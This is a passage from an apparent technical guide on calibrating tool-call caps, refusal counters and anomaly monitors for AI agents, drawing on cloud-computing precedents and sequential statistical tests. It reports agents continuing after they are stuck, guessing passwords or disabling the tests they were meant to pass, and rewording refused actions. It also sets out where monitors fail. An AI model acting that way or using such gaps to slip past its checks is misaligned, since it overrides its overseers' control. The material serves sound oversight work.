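| Pareto, index 2 | 0.7% | 69 | 216% |

The same 20 percent margin therefore removes nearly all false alarms for the normal distribution but less than a third for the Pareto. These figures assume that the operator knows the true 99th percentile. With 100 pilot runs, the standard error of the estimated percentile is roughly 6 percent of its value for the normal distribution, 22 percent for the exponential and 50 percent for the Pareto. With 1,000 runs, the errors fall to about 2, 7 and 16 percent. So 20 percent headroom is ample when runs are similar in length, but for heavy-tailed work it may not even cover the sampling error of a small pilot.

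A pilot can roughly indicate the shape of the distribution. The 99th percentile is about 1.6 times the median in the normal example, 6.6 times in the exponential and about 7 times in the Pareto. The last two ratios are too close to distinguish the exponential from the Pareto. The difference shows only further out, where the 99.9th percentile is 1.5 times the 99th for the exponential and 3.2 times for the Pareto, but estimating the 99.9th percentile takes thousands of runs.

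### Fitting the tail

Extreme-value theory tries to get more from the data by fitting a curve to the longest runs and extending it. In the usual method, called peaks over threshold, the operator picks a high threshold u, such as the 90th percentile, and looks only at how far the longer runs exceed it. For a wide range of distributions, these excesses approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

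P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ describes how heavy the tail is. A ξ of 0 gives an exponential tail, and 0.5 gives a Pareto tail of index 2. The mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more, and a negative ξ implies a maximum that no run can exceed.

With the threshold at the 90th percentile, one run in ten exceeds u. To find the 99.9th percentile, the operator needs the excess that only one in a hundred of those runs exceeds:

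cap = u + (σ/ξ)(100^ξ − 1)

Suppose u is 30 calls and σ is 10. If ξ is 0.5, the cap is 210 calls. If ξ is 0, the formula becomes u + σ × ln 100 and the cap is 76 calls. If ξ is 1, the cap is 1,020 calls.

A pilot of 300 runs is too small to show which of these is right. Only 30 runs exceed the 90th percentile, and the standard error of ξ is approximately (1 + ξ) divided by the square root of that number. For a true ξ of 0.5, the standard error is 0.27, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 0 to 1. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 requires 225 runs above the 90th percentile, or 2,250 runs in total. An operator with that many runs could nearly estimate the 99.9th percentile directly. The method makes most sense for even rarer events, and for agents whose longest runs all come from the same kind of work. If the longest runs are a mixture of research reports and undetected loops, the fitted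 curve doesn't describe either group.

Even an approximate tail index can help in setting a cap by cost. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI agents that test computer systems for weaknesses, considers security tools that usually finish quickly but sometimes run almost forever. It models their running times as Pareto. If the index is 1 or less, an uncapped tool has an infinite expected running time. If a completed run is worth v and each unit of time costs c, the most profitable cap is

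best cap = a × v / c

where a is again the tail index. The reasoning carries over to tool calls. If a finished report is worth $30, each call costs $0.50 and the index is 2, the best cap is 120 calls. A run that has lasted 120 calls has a chance of about 2/120 of finishing with the next one, and that chance is worth $0.50, exactly the price of the call.

The formula depends on run lengths having a heavy tail, meaning that the longer a run has lasted, the less likely it is to finish soon. In an exponential distribution, the chance of finishing stays constant, so if the first call was worth making, every later one is too, and cost is no reason to set a cap. Runaway loops justify a cap even then, because a run that has lasted unusually long is increasingly likely to be stuck in one.

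### Rules from web services and cloud monitoring

Web services have set limits from observed traffic for years. Cloudflare's *Volumetric Abuse Detection* recommends rate limits for each operation of a customer's web service, such as logging in or resetting a password. It counts each session's requests in ten-minute periods over the previous seven days. The customer sees the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of these counts, a single recommended threshold, and a rating of Cloudflare's confidence in it.

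Cloudflare advises customers to use its overall recommendation rather than a single percentile, because a limit based on one percentile can cause false positives when there are many outliers. For example, 1 percent of periods exceed the 99th percentile, and they may belong to a few heavy but legitimate users, whom the limit would block repeatedly. Cloudflare does not publish the formula for the overall recommendation, but says it accounts for variation across all sessions. When confidence is low, Cloudflare suggests starting in log mode, which records violations without blocking anyone.

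Under an earlier version of the rule, Cloudflare required at least 50 distinct sessions within 24 hours before it recommended anything. Fifty independent counts are too few to estimate a 99th percentile, because there is a 61 percent chance that all of them fall below the true value. Each session can supply many ten-minute counts, but counts from the same session are not independent. Setting the limit too low is less of a problem for web traffic than for an agent's run, because a blocked client can usually retry.

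For agents themselves, AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* suggests alerts when a session's tokens reach five times the session average, when tool calls reach three times their baseline rate, and when the cost of a workflow with several agents reaches twice its historical average. It also suggests an alert when an agent's stored memory doubles within an hour. For AWS's automatic anomaly detection, it suggests a warning at two standard deviations and a critical alert at three. It presents the multiples as reasonable starting points but gives no data on how often they raise false alarms.

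For a single count per run, the share of normal runs above each threshold would be:

| Threshold | Normal, mean 20, standard deviation 5 | Exponential | Pareto, index 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × average | practically 0 | 0.7% | 1% |
| 3 × average | practically 0 | 5% | 2.8% |
| 2 × average | 0.003% | 13.5% | 6.3% |
| Average + 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 5% | not defined |
| Average + 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 1.8% | not defined |

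The Pareto distribution has no entry in the last two rows because its standard deviation is infinite at an index of 2. A value calculated from pilot data would still be finite, but it would tend to grow as the pilot got larger.

Five times the average is close to the 99th percentile for the two skewed distributions. Thirty runs are enough to estimate the average of an exponential distribution with a standard error of about 18 percent, so five times the average is a sensible temporary limit for an agent with little history. It fails when an agent does different kinds of work. Suppose that in the pilot of 950 lookups and 50 reports, lookups average 4 calls and reports average 34. The overall average is 5.5 calls, and five times that is about 28, fewer than many ordinary reports need.

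The standard-deviation alerts make more sense for averages over many runs than for individual runs. An hourly average over a thousand sessions is close to normally distributed even if single sessions are not, provided their tail is not too heavy. AWS's detector also learns daily and seasonal patterns, so it compares a Monday morning with the predicted value for that time. But averages can hide extreme runs. If one session in a thousand uses 50 times the usual number of tokens, the average rises by only about 5 percent.

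### Autopilot and Kubernetes

The closest precedent for a percentile plus a margin comes from computing centres. Google's Autopilot, which Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues (2020), in *Autopilot*, describe, sets limits on the processor time and memory that each program may use. A program that exceeds its memory limit may be killed. One version of Autopilot summarizes recent use with a statistic that depends on how well the program tolerates running short:

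| Resource and type of program | Statistic |
|---|---|
| Processor, background work | Average |
| Processor, programs that answer users | 90th or 95th percentile |
| Memory, intermediate tolerance of being killed | 60th percentile or half the peak, whichever is larger |
| Memory, low tolerance | 98th percentile |
| Memory, minimal tolerance | Recent peak |

Autopilot then adds a margin of 10 to 15 percent, or less for large limits, and applies the highest recommendation of the past hour. The weight given to older data halves every 12 hours for processor use and every 48 hours for memory. Limits can therefore rise quickly when demand grows but fall slowly afterwards.

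Autopilot's percentiles give more weight to periods of heavy use. Rzadca and colleagues give the example of a program whose load is 1 for nine units of time and 10 for one unit. The 90th percentile by time is 1, but a limit of 1 would leave nearly half of the total load above it. The 90th percentile weighted by load is 10.

The same weighting can matter for agents. In the pilot of lookups and reports, the cap of 48 stops six runs in 1,000. If those six average 70 calls, they account for 420 of the pilot's 5,500 calls, or almost 8 percent. The longest run has 90 calls, which is 1.6 percent of the total, so the 99th percentile weighted by calls is 90 and the cap with 20 percent headroom is 108. This weighting protects long tasks, which suits an operator who values them most, but it also makes the cap more sensitive to a single looping run.

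A more advanced version of Autopilot chooses the margin separately for each program. It calculates how often each possible limit would have been too low or too high in the past, weights each type of error by how serious it is, adds a penalty for changing the limit often, and picks the limit with the lowest total. This works because its usage data normally show how much a program would have used under any limit. An agent operator has the same information only for runs that no cap cut short.

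Programs with manually set limits left 46 to 60 percent of their allowance unused on average, compared with 31 percent under the simple version of Autopilot and 23 percent under the advanced one. Among 500 programs that switched to Autopilot, unused allowance fell from 75 to 20 percent. Google also reports a tenfold reduction in the number of programs that suffered severely from running out of memory. Part of that reduction may be because Autopilot also switched programs from hard memory limits to soft ones, which let a program exceed its limit while the machine has memory to spare.

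Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running programs on groups of machines, has a similar tool. The tool, described in Kubernetes' *Vertical Pod Autoscaling*, recommends a target for each program, with a lower and an upper bound. By default, it bases the target on the 90th percentile of recent use and the bounds on the 50th and 95th, using eight days of history and a 15 percent margin. Operators can run additional recommenders with other percentiles, and Kubernetes' example uses the 50th, 90th and 95th for frugal, standard and performance profiles.

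These percentiles are lower than the 99th because the target is mainly a reservation. A program may use more than it has reserved, up to a separate limit. By default, Kubernetes scales that limit in proportion to the reservation, so a limit that began at twice the reservation stays at twice. Using the 90th percentile plus 15 percent as a hard cap on agents would stop far more work. For an exponential distribution, it would cut off about 7 percent of normal runs.

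After a program is killed for running out of memory, Kubernetes raises its recommended memory to 1.2 times the amount in use or to that amount plus 100 mebibytes (MiB), whichever is larger. The fixed addition therefore applies below 500 MiB and the multiplier above it. Agent caps could combine a multiplier and a fixed addition in the same way, but raising a cap automatically after each stop would be unwise, because an agent stuck in a loop would get a higher cap each time.

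Generous limits are also more attractive for agents than for servers. Reserved memory costs money even when idle, so Google saves money by trimming it, whereas a tool call that an agent is allowed to make but never makes costs nothing. The only drawback of a loose cap is the additional damage a faulty run can do before it stops.

### The case for round fixed ceilings

Some developers skip the percentile and choose a generous round number. *AGIBenchmark* planned to calibrate its limits on practice tasks. It dropped that plan on November 19, 2026, two days before freezing the test's rules, and used the widest of the limits it had listed in advance. Each run could make up to 64 tool calls and 48 model requests. The benchmark's own reference solutions needed between 10 and 18 tool calls, so the tool-call cap was more than three times what the longest one needed.

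Of 1,080 runs, 46 ended at a numerical limit: 23 at the limit on total output, 11 at the limit on model requests, and 12 when an output limit cut off the model's last reply before it acted. None ended at the tool-call cap, partly because an agent that makes one tool call per request runs out of requests first. A detector that looks for repeated identical actions or errors stopped another 35 runs. The two models that solved the most tasks reached a limit only once in 144 runs.

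The practice set provided little data for calibrating the limits because it contained only eight kinds of task. Eight independent values have a 92 percent chance of all falling below the true 99th percentile. A benchmark also needs the same limits for every model, and limits fitted to how some models behave could have put others at a disadvantage. An operator who runs one agent on one kind of work has neither problem and can collect hundreds of traces in ordinary use.

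A fixed ceiling can also come from the structure of the software. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) considers workflows that limit the attempts at each step but let a later failure send work back to an earlier step. If the whole workflow shares a budget of R such repairs, the total number of attempts can't exceed R + 1 times the sum of the steps' individual limits. A workflow with five steps, three attempts per step and two shared repairs can make at most 45 attempts. The operator can calculate this maximum without a pilot. Giving each step its own repair budget would break the guarantee, because two steps could keep sending work back to each other forever.

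Round ceilings work least well for short tasks, such as lookups that never need more than five calls. Much as Kubernetes lets operators set a fixed minimum and maximum that override values derived from data, agent operators can combine the methods, using a percentile to set a soft cap and an affordable loss to set a hard one. Suppose the pilot's 99th percentile is 40 calls, a call costs $3 and the operator is willing to lose $600 on a faulty run. The soft cap would raise an alert at 48 calls, 20% above the percentile, and the hard cap would stop the run at 200. Even with a Pareto tail of index 2, only about 4 normal runs in 10,000 would reach the hard cap, compared with 69 if the hard cap were 48.

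## Escalation counters: when repeated events should stop an agent

A cap on tool calls is set above the longest normal runs, so a run that goes wrong early can waste most of its allowed calls before the cap stops it. Escalation counters can stop such a run sooner because the events they count are rare in ordinary work. The operator must decide how many of these events should stop the agent and what lowers the count.

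### Four kinds of counter

- A consecutive counter adds one for each bad event and returns to zero after any good one. It detects an agent stuck at a single obstacle.
- A cumulative counter adds one for each bad event and does not fall during the session. It detects trouble that keeps coming back, however much good work lies in between.
- A sliding-window counter covers only the last so many actions or minutes. It detects a high recent rate and needs no reset, because old events drop out.
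- A decaying counter rises with each bad event and falls gradually with good ones or with time. It also detects a high recent rate, but old events fade instead of dropping out all at once.

Suppose a safety check refuses eight of an agent's twelve actions. The decaying counter adds 1 for each refusal and subtracts 0.5 for each allowed action, but never falls below zero. A dash means the counter has already stopped the agent.

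| Action | Outcome | Consecutive (stops at 3) | Cumulative (stops at 5) | Last five actions (stops at 4) | Decaying (stops at 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refused | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | allowed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | refused | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | refused | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | allowed | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | allowed | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 7 | refused | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 8 | refused | 2 | **5** | 3 | 3.5 |
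| 9 | allowed | 0 | – | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | refused | 1 | – | 3 | **4** |
| 11 | refused | 2 | – | **4** | – |
| 12 | refused | **3** | – | – | – |

The order in which the counters stop the agent depends on both their limits and their resets. If the agent had alternated strictly between refused and allowed actions, the consecutive counter would never have passed 1 and the window would never have held more than 3 refusals. The cumulative counter would have stopped the agent at its fifth refusal and the decaying counter at its seventh.

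### Claude Code's refusal counters

Claude Code's auto mode combines a consecutive counter with a cumulative one. In this mode, the agent works without asking the user to approve each step. A classifier model checks riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests, before they run, while file reads and most edits inside the project skip the check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the run continues after a refusal, which the agent receives as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops the model and brings in the user. In the original design, it ended the process if no user was present.

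Anthropic has since changed the last rule. According to *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code no longer ends a run when there is no user to ask. It doesn't carry out the refused action, but the agent keeps working. The counters therefore can't end an unattended run that is stuck, so the operator needs a separate cap on calls or time. When a user is present, auto mode pauses at either limit and resumes once the user approves the pending action. Any allowed action resets the consecutive count. The total count lasts for the whole session and resets only when it reaches its own limit of twenty. Users can't change either limit.

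These thresholds affect many people because auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's paid plans in August 2026. Most sessions don't get close to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, only about 10 percent of sessions included any refusal.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, checks each action first, and a slower stage then reasons about the actions the filter flagged. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The filter alone flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions. The full pipeline refused 0.4 percent, but let through more dangerous actions than the filter alone would.

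Anthropic argues that even a 0.4 percent false-alarm rate would be a serious problem if every false alarm ended the session. At that rate, a session of 1,000 checked actions has a 98 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Because the agent can try another way, a false alarm usually leads to only one retry.

### How often harmless work reaches the limits

Suppose that the classifier wrongly refuses each harmless action with probability p, independently of the others. On average, twenty refusals take 20/p actions, and the first three in a row take

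(1 − p³) / ((1 − p) × p³)

| | p = 0.4% (full pipeline) | p = 8.5% (first stage alone) |
|---|---|---|
| False refusals expected in 1,000 checked actions | 4 | 85 |
| Average number of actions until the twentieth | 5,000 | 235 |
| Chance of three in a row within 1,000 actions | 1 in 16,000 | 43% |
| Average number of actions until three in a row | 15.7 million | 1,780 |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, a session of 1,000 checked actions almost never reaches either limit. The chance of twenty false refusals is about 1 in 100 million. With the first stage alone, the counters would be useless, because harmless work would reach the total of twenty after a few hundred actions. A limit on refusals therefore makes sense only when considered with the false-alarm rate of the check that produces them.

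A total that never resets also limits session length. If 0.4 percent of harmless actions are refused, the chance of reaching twenty refusals is 0.3 percent after 2,500 checked actions, 53 percent after 5,000 and 98 percent after 7,500. A user at the keyboard would see one extra approval prompt about every 5,000 actions, which is a minor interruption. The original rule for unattended runs would have stopped most very long runs even if the agent had done nothing wrong.

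OpenAI's Codex counts refusals in a sliding window instead of keeping a running total. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex interrupts the agent after three consecutive refusals, or after ten in the last 50 reviews of the same turn. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that OpenAI's reviewer accepted 99.1 percent of a sample of actions that users had approved, so it wrongly refused about 0.9 percent. At that rate, harmless work would reach a fixed total of twenty refusals after about 2,200 reviews, but would practically never reach ten in 50, however long the turn lasted. Even if the reviewer wrongly refused 8.5 percent of actions, the chance of at least ten refusals in any given 50 reviews would be only 0.9 percent.

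The window, by contrast, can miss refusals that are infrequent but steady. An agent with one refusal in every ten reviews, evenly spaced, never has more than five in the last 50, so it could continue indefinitely. A limit of twenty total refusals would stop it after 200 reviews. An operator who wants both protections can keep the window and add a limit on total refusals that rises with the session's length, such as twenty per 5,000 checked actions.

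### Why refusals cluster

The independence assumption fails as soon as an agent retries. After a refusal, the agent still has the same task and often proposes a similar action. The classifier judges it with the same user instructions and the same missing information, so a second refusal is much more likely than the first. False-alarm rates also differ between sessions. Anthropic notes that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about the user's infrastructure. A session that depends on an unfamiliar server may have a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, while most sessions have almost no false alarms. At 5 percent, the twentieth refusal comes after about 400 actions.

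When refusals cluster, the consecutive counter is much more likely to stop a harmless session. At an overall rate of 0.4 percent, 1,000 harmless actions bring four refusals on average. If half of all refusals lead directly to another, those four form two clusters on average, and a quarter of clusters reach a length of three. The session then has about a 39 percent chance of reaching the limit, compared with 1 in 16,000 if refusals were independent. Even if only one refusal in ten leads to another, the chance is 3.5 percent.

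Nobody has published the real repeat rate for harmless actions, but agents often recover after a refusal. In a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, the reviewer checked 720 actions and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. More generally, Trębacz and colleagues say the agent finds an acceptable solution after more than half of refusals. The instructions that accompany a refusal probably help. In Codex, they tell the agent not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround, and either to continue with a "materially safer alternative" or to ask the user.

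An operator should read the counters differently when refusals are clustered. Three refusals in a row may come from one misunderstanding that a person can quickly clear up. Twenty refusals spread over a session are more likely to have several causes, although retrying one blocked command twenty times would produce the same total. Counting each blocked objective once, regardless of retries, would distinguish the two cases, but the software would have to recognise when different commands are meant to achieve the same result.

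### ClawSentry's frequency rules

ClawSentry, an open-source security monitor for agents, records what each refused action would have done and to what target (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026). It can then recognise the same attempt when the agent rewords the command or switches to another tool. An unrelated allowed action does not erase the record. In 300 test runs with unsafe skill packages, this check triggered 483 times, or about 1.6 times per run.

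ClawSentry also counts ordinary tool calls in short time windows, with these defaults:

| Calls | Window | Average rate | Effect on the session's risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to one tool | 5 seconds | 2 per second | Sets it to 2 |
| 20 to one tool | 60 seconds | 1 every 3 seconds | Raises it to at least 1 |
| 60 to all tools together | 60 seconds | 1 per second | Raises it to at least 1 |

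None of these rules stops the agent. The session's risk level contributes to a score that helps decide how closely ClawSentry reviews the next action. In the high-security settings that Wang and colleagues used for their benchmarks, each point of session risk adds 0.25 to the score. If nothing else is suspicious, ten calls in five seconds give a score of 0.5, the threshold for medium risk. High risk starts at 1.2 and critical risk at 1.8.

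This caution is sensible, because fast calls are weak evidence of trouble. A legitimate message that requests 13 searches at once could break the five-second rule immediately, and 13 is the most tools that any message in *IdeaTrail* requested. The looping accounting agent made more than four calls a second, so it would have broken the limit of 60 calls a minute within about 15 seconds. But a loop that makes one call every four seconds breaks none of the rules, so a cap on total calls is still needed as well.

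### Sequential tests

Simple counters give every bad event the same weight, and they either ignore good events or let a single one erase the past. A sequential test calculates the weights from two assumed rates, one for healthy agents and one for faulty agents. Each event adds

w = ln(probability if faulty / probability if healthy)

If 5 percent of a healthy agent's actions fail and 25 percent of a faulty agent's do, each failure adds ln(0.25/0.05) = 1.61 to the score and each success adds ln(0.75/0.95) = −0.24. It therefore takes about seven successes to offset one failure.

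The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, adds up these weights until the sum crosses an upper or a lower boundary. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) applies it to groups of agents that debate a question. The debate ends when the sum crosses the upper boundary, which means that the agents agree, or the lower one, which means that they don't. To stop faulty agents, an operator can set the upper boundary at ln(1/α), so that at most a share α of healthy runs will reach it, however long they last.

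For α = 1 percent, the boundary is 4.61. Three failures at the start of a run add up to 4.83 and stop the agent. If successes come in between, stopping the agent takes four failures, with at most seven successes among them. With these rates, the test therefore starts out much like the rule of three failures in a row, except that one success no longer resets the count.

The test assumes that an agent is healthy or faulty from the start, but many agents become faulty partway through a run. A healthy agent's sum falls by about 0.14 per action, so after 100 actions it is near −14. If the agent then becomes faulty, the sum rises by about 0.23 per action and takes roughly 85 actions to reach the boundary instead of 20.

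The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, avoids this by never letting the sum fall below zero:

S(new) = max(0, S + w), stopping when S ≥ h

*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses this method, which it credits to Page (1954), to find the step at which a model's reasoning turns from uncertain to confident. At each step, S equals the strongest evidence for a change, taken over all possible starting points up to then. Even a healthy agent will eventually reach the threshold h by chance, so the operator chooses h based on the average time between false alarms.

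Many home-made counters are CUSUM tests whose weights nobody chose deliberately. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any counter that rises on failure, falls on success and stops at zero. The paper studies stored answers that go out of date, but the same mathematics applies to agents. If 5 percent of events are failures when an agent is healthy, a counter that adds 1 for a failure and subtracts 1 for a success is the ideal test for a jump in the failure rate to 95 percent. By the same reasoning, the decaying counter in the twelve-action example is tuned to detect a jump to about 76 percent.

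Counters that weight failures and successes equally are slow to detect smaller rises in the failure rate. If the rate rises only to 25 percent, successes still outnumber failures three to one, so the counter keeps drifting back to zero. Zhou and colleagues calculated the delay for counters that raise a false alarm about once in 160,000 healthy events. A counter that adds 7 for each failure and subtracts 1 for each success needs 41 events to detect the rise to 25 percent, while an equally weighted counter needs about 230. At one false alarm in 3 million events, the delays are 54 and about 700 events.

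Counters that can build up unlimited credit do even worse. Zhou and colleagues examined two published memory systems, ACE and ExpeL, whose scoring rules allow this. In the same example, the chance of never detecting the change is at least 50 percent for one and 89 percent for the other. An operator who subtracts points for good behaviour should therefore never let the counter fall below zero.

An operator can set the escalation threshold from pilot data by replaying the counter over every pilot trace, recording its highest value in each run, and setting the threshold at a chosen rank among these maxima, as for any other cap. This accounts for clustered refusals automatically, provided the pilot used the same classifier and let the agent retry. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a similar method, a CUSUM monitor that takes its threshold from healthy runs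 only, and notes that the monitor catches slow drift that a statistic with a short memory misses.

Without such a calibration, clustering can break the guarantee. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) analyses a related test that revokes an agent's permission to operate once the evidence ratio reaches 1/α. The test controls false alarms even when events are dependent, provided the chance of a bad event never exceeds the assumed healthy rate at any step, whatever happened before. A harmless retry after a refusal violates this condition. One remedy is to give repeated refusals their own weight. If a refusal leads to another 50 percent of the time in healthy runs and 80 percent of the time in faulty ones, the second refusal should add only ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47.

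Even a well-designed test can stop runs that should continue when the signals are weak. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, used past runs to learn simple rules, such as "the agent repeated an action and the call failed", and accumulated evidence each time a rule fired. On a set of real software bugs, with a small model as the programming agent, this monitor saved 34 percent of the tokens by stopping runs early, but it also stopped 13.6 percent of the runs that needed no intervention. That may be acceptable for this agent, which solved fewer than one task in five, but for an agent that usually succeeds, the lost work could easily outweigh the savings.

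### Agents that keep going after they are stuck

An agent could also stop itself and ask for help, but many don't. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 102 software repair tasks to which they had added faults. Some faults were permanent barriers, such as source files that the agent had no permission to change. Others cleared after one or two retries. For each permanent barrier, written rules defined what the agent had to observe to have enough evidence that only outside help could solve the problem.

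Each run had a generous limit of 80 steps. A team might choose such a limit from pilot data, since 98.5 percent of runs with no fault or a temporary one finished within it. In runs with permanent barriers, the agents almost always gathered enough evidence to tell that they were stuck, on average by about step 7.5. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34 percent continued until the limit ended the run. A cap that suited normal work therefore allowed about ten times as many steps as the agents needed to find out that they were stuck.

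In 3.9 percent of these runs, the extra steps also included an unsafe attempt, such as guessing an administrator's password or disabling the tests the agent was supposed to pass. The researchers found no unsafe attempts before the agent had enough evidence.

They then gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it:

| Runs with a permanent barrier | Without the tool | With the tool |
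|---|---|---|
| Average step at which evidence was sufficient | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Average tool calls after that | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Ended within ten steps of that point | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Continued to the limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Unsafe attempt after that point | 3.9% | 0.7% |

The tool made the agents more willing to act on the evidence but did not help them find it sooner. Its effect depended heavily on the model. The share of runs that reached the limit fell by 73 percentage points for Kimi K2.5 and 65 for Claude Haiku 4.5, while the two GPT-5.6 models had never reached it even without the tool. The smaller Qwen3-Coder model used the tool in only 20 percent of runs with permanent barriers. An operator therefore can't assume that a new model will ask for help just because the previous one did.

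For that model, Chen, Zhao and colleagues added a monitor to the harness. When the recorded errors matched a known pattern, such as a denied edit followed by a failed attempt to change the file's permissions, the monitor reminded the agent to review what it could still do and gave it a partly completed request for help. In a separate set of tasks, the agent asked for help in 43 percent of runs with permanent barriers, up from 16 percent. The researchers removed the barrier after each accepted request, and the share of these tasks the agent solved rose from 8 to 22 percent. Results on tasks without faults hardly changed.

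Asking for help too early is also a problem. One temporary fault blocked two calls and then disappeared. With the new tool available, ten runs gave up on it without having changed any code, nine of them by the same GPT-5.6 model. The researchers' evidence rules account for this with a counter of consecutive failures. A lost connection counts as permanent only after three failures in a row, because the temporary version produces the same error twice. For a read-only file system, one explicit error message is enough.

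## Balancing false alarms, misses and reviewers' attention

Tightening a cap or counter produces more false alarms and fewer misses. The best setting depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and how common attacks are, and a pilot of normal work doesn't reveal either.

### The expected-cost rule

For a single limit, the average cost of mistakes per run is

cost = p × β × M + (1 − p) × α × F

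where p is the share of runs that are attacks, β the share of attacks that the limit misses, α the share of legitimate runs that it stops, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. The operator chooses the limit with the lowest total.

Ulvila and Gaffney (2003) apply this rule in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* to software that watches computer networks for break-ins. Their version also lets the operator ignore every alarm, or treat every session as an attack, when that is better. In their main example, a miss counts as 500 times as bad as a false alarm. Ignoring the alarms is best if fewer than about 1 session in 15 million is an attack, and treating every session as an attack is best if more than about 1 in 140 is. Between these rates, the best setting becomes more sensitive as attacks become more common. In a 1998 test that simulated traffic at an air force base,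 43 of 660,000 sessions were attacks. At that rate, the best setting caught 72 percent of attacks and raised a false alarm in 0.015 percent of harmless sessions, far below the 1 percent that a limit at the 99th percentile allows.

Setting a cap at a percentile of normal runs fixes only the false-alarm rate, α. The miss rate, β, remains unknown because a clean pilot contains no attacks. An attack that needs ten calls stays under a cap of 48, however carefully the operator estimated the percentile.

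In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested monitors that read a model's internal activity to predict whether an agent will carry out instructions planted by an attacker. Given one harmful and one harmless attempt, one monitor scored the harmful attempt higher about 92 percent of the time. But with its threshold set to allow 5 percent false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained a harmful attempt. Gao had wanted at least 40 such cases and labels the sample insufficient, though a monitor that worked at that threshold would be unlikely to miss all 38 by chance. For two related monitors, thresholds intended to give 10 percent false alarms gave 18.7 and 20 percent on new cases.

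### One attack in 10,000 runs

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 runs a day and one of them is an attack. A cap stops 1 percent of legitimate runs and 60 percent of attacks. On an average day it produces 100 false alarms and 0.6 true ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real. The general formula is

odds that an alarm is real = odds of an attack × (1 − β) / α

An attack is 60 times as likely as a legitimate run to hit the cap, but legitimate runs outnumber attacks by 9,999 to 1. The cap therefore raises about 167 false alarms for every attack it stops.

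When judging whether an alarm is real, people tend to overlook how rare the event is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) considered a small computer network with a million log records a day, 20 of them produced by intruders. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, it can flag only 1 in 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alarms are to be real. If it flags 1 in 1,000, about 2 percent of its alarms are real. The detection rate matters much less. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, catching only 70 percent of intrusions lowers the share of real alarms from 66 to 58 percent. Axelsson expected security staff to stop trusting a system well before half its alarms were false. He based this on studies of operators in power stations and factories, because no experiments on security staff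 existed.

The problem is hard to see in benchmarks because they contain so many attacks. For this reason, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids scores that depend on the proportion of attacks. One part of its benchmark has 582 harmful traces and 583 harmless ones. If a monitor caught 90 percent of the harmful traces and flagged 10 percent of the harmless ones, 90 percent of its alarms would be correct. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, but with one attack in 10,000 runs, only about 0.1 percent of its alarms would be correct.

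Call caps work better against faults, which are usually more common than attacks. If 20 of the 10,000 runs were stuck in loops and the cap stopped all of them, about one alarm in six would be for a real fault.

Rare true alarms can still justify a cap if misses are expensive enough. Suppose each false alarm costs $5 in lost work and checking. A looser cap would stop only 0.1 percent of legitimate runs but also only 40 percent of attacks. The average daily costs would be:

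| Loss from each missed attack | No cap | Loose cap (10 false alarms, 40% of attacks caught) | Tight cap (100 false alarms, 60% caught) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | $110 | $540 |
| $1,000 | $1,000 | $650 | $900 |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | $6,050 | $4,500 |

The tight cap is the cheaper of the two when a missed attack costs more than $2,250. The operator could not have determined from the pilot data which row applies.

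### A second check or a second signal

An operator can reduce false alarms without moving the cap by checking each flagged run again. Suppose a second check clears 95 percent of the harmless runs it sees and confirms 80 percent of the attacks. Alternatively, the operator could add a second signal that, like the cap, fires on 1 percent of legitimate runs and 60 percent of attacks. If the errors are independent, the results are:

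| Arrangement | False alarms a day | Attacks caught a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap alone | 100 | 0.60 | 0.6% |
| Cap, then the second check | 5 | 0.48 | 9% |
| Stop only if both signals fire | 1 | 0.36 | 26% |
| Stop if either signal fires | 199 | 0.84 | 0.4% |

Flagging a run only when two signals agree removes most false alarms but misses more attacks, while flagging it when either signal fires catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. The benefit of combining signals depends heavily on how independent they are. A token cap adds little to a tool-call cap because the two flag many of the same runs. A more useful second signal measures something other than length, such as where the agent sends data.

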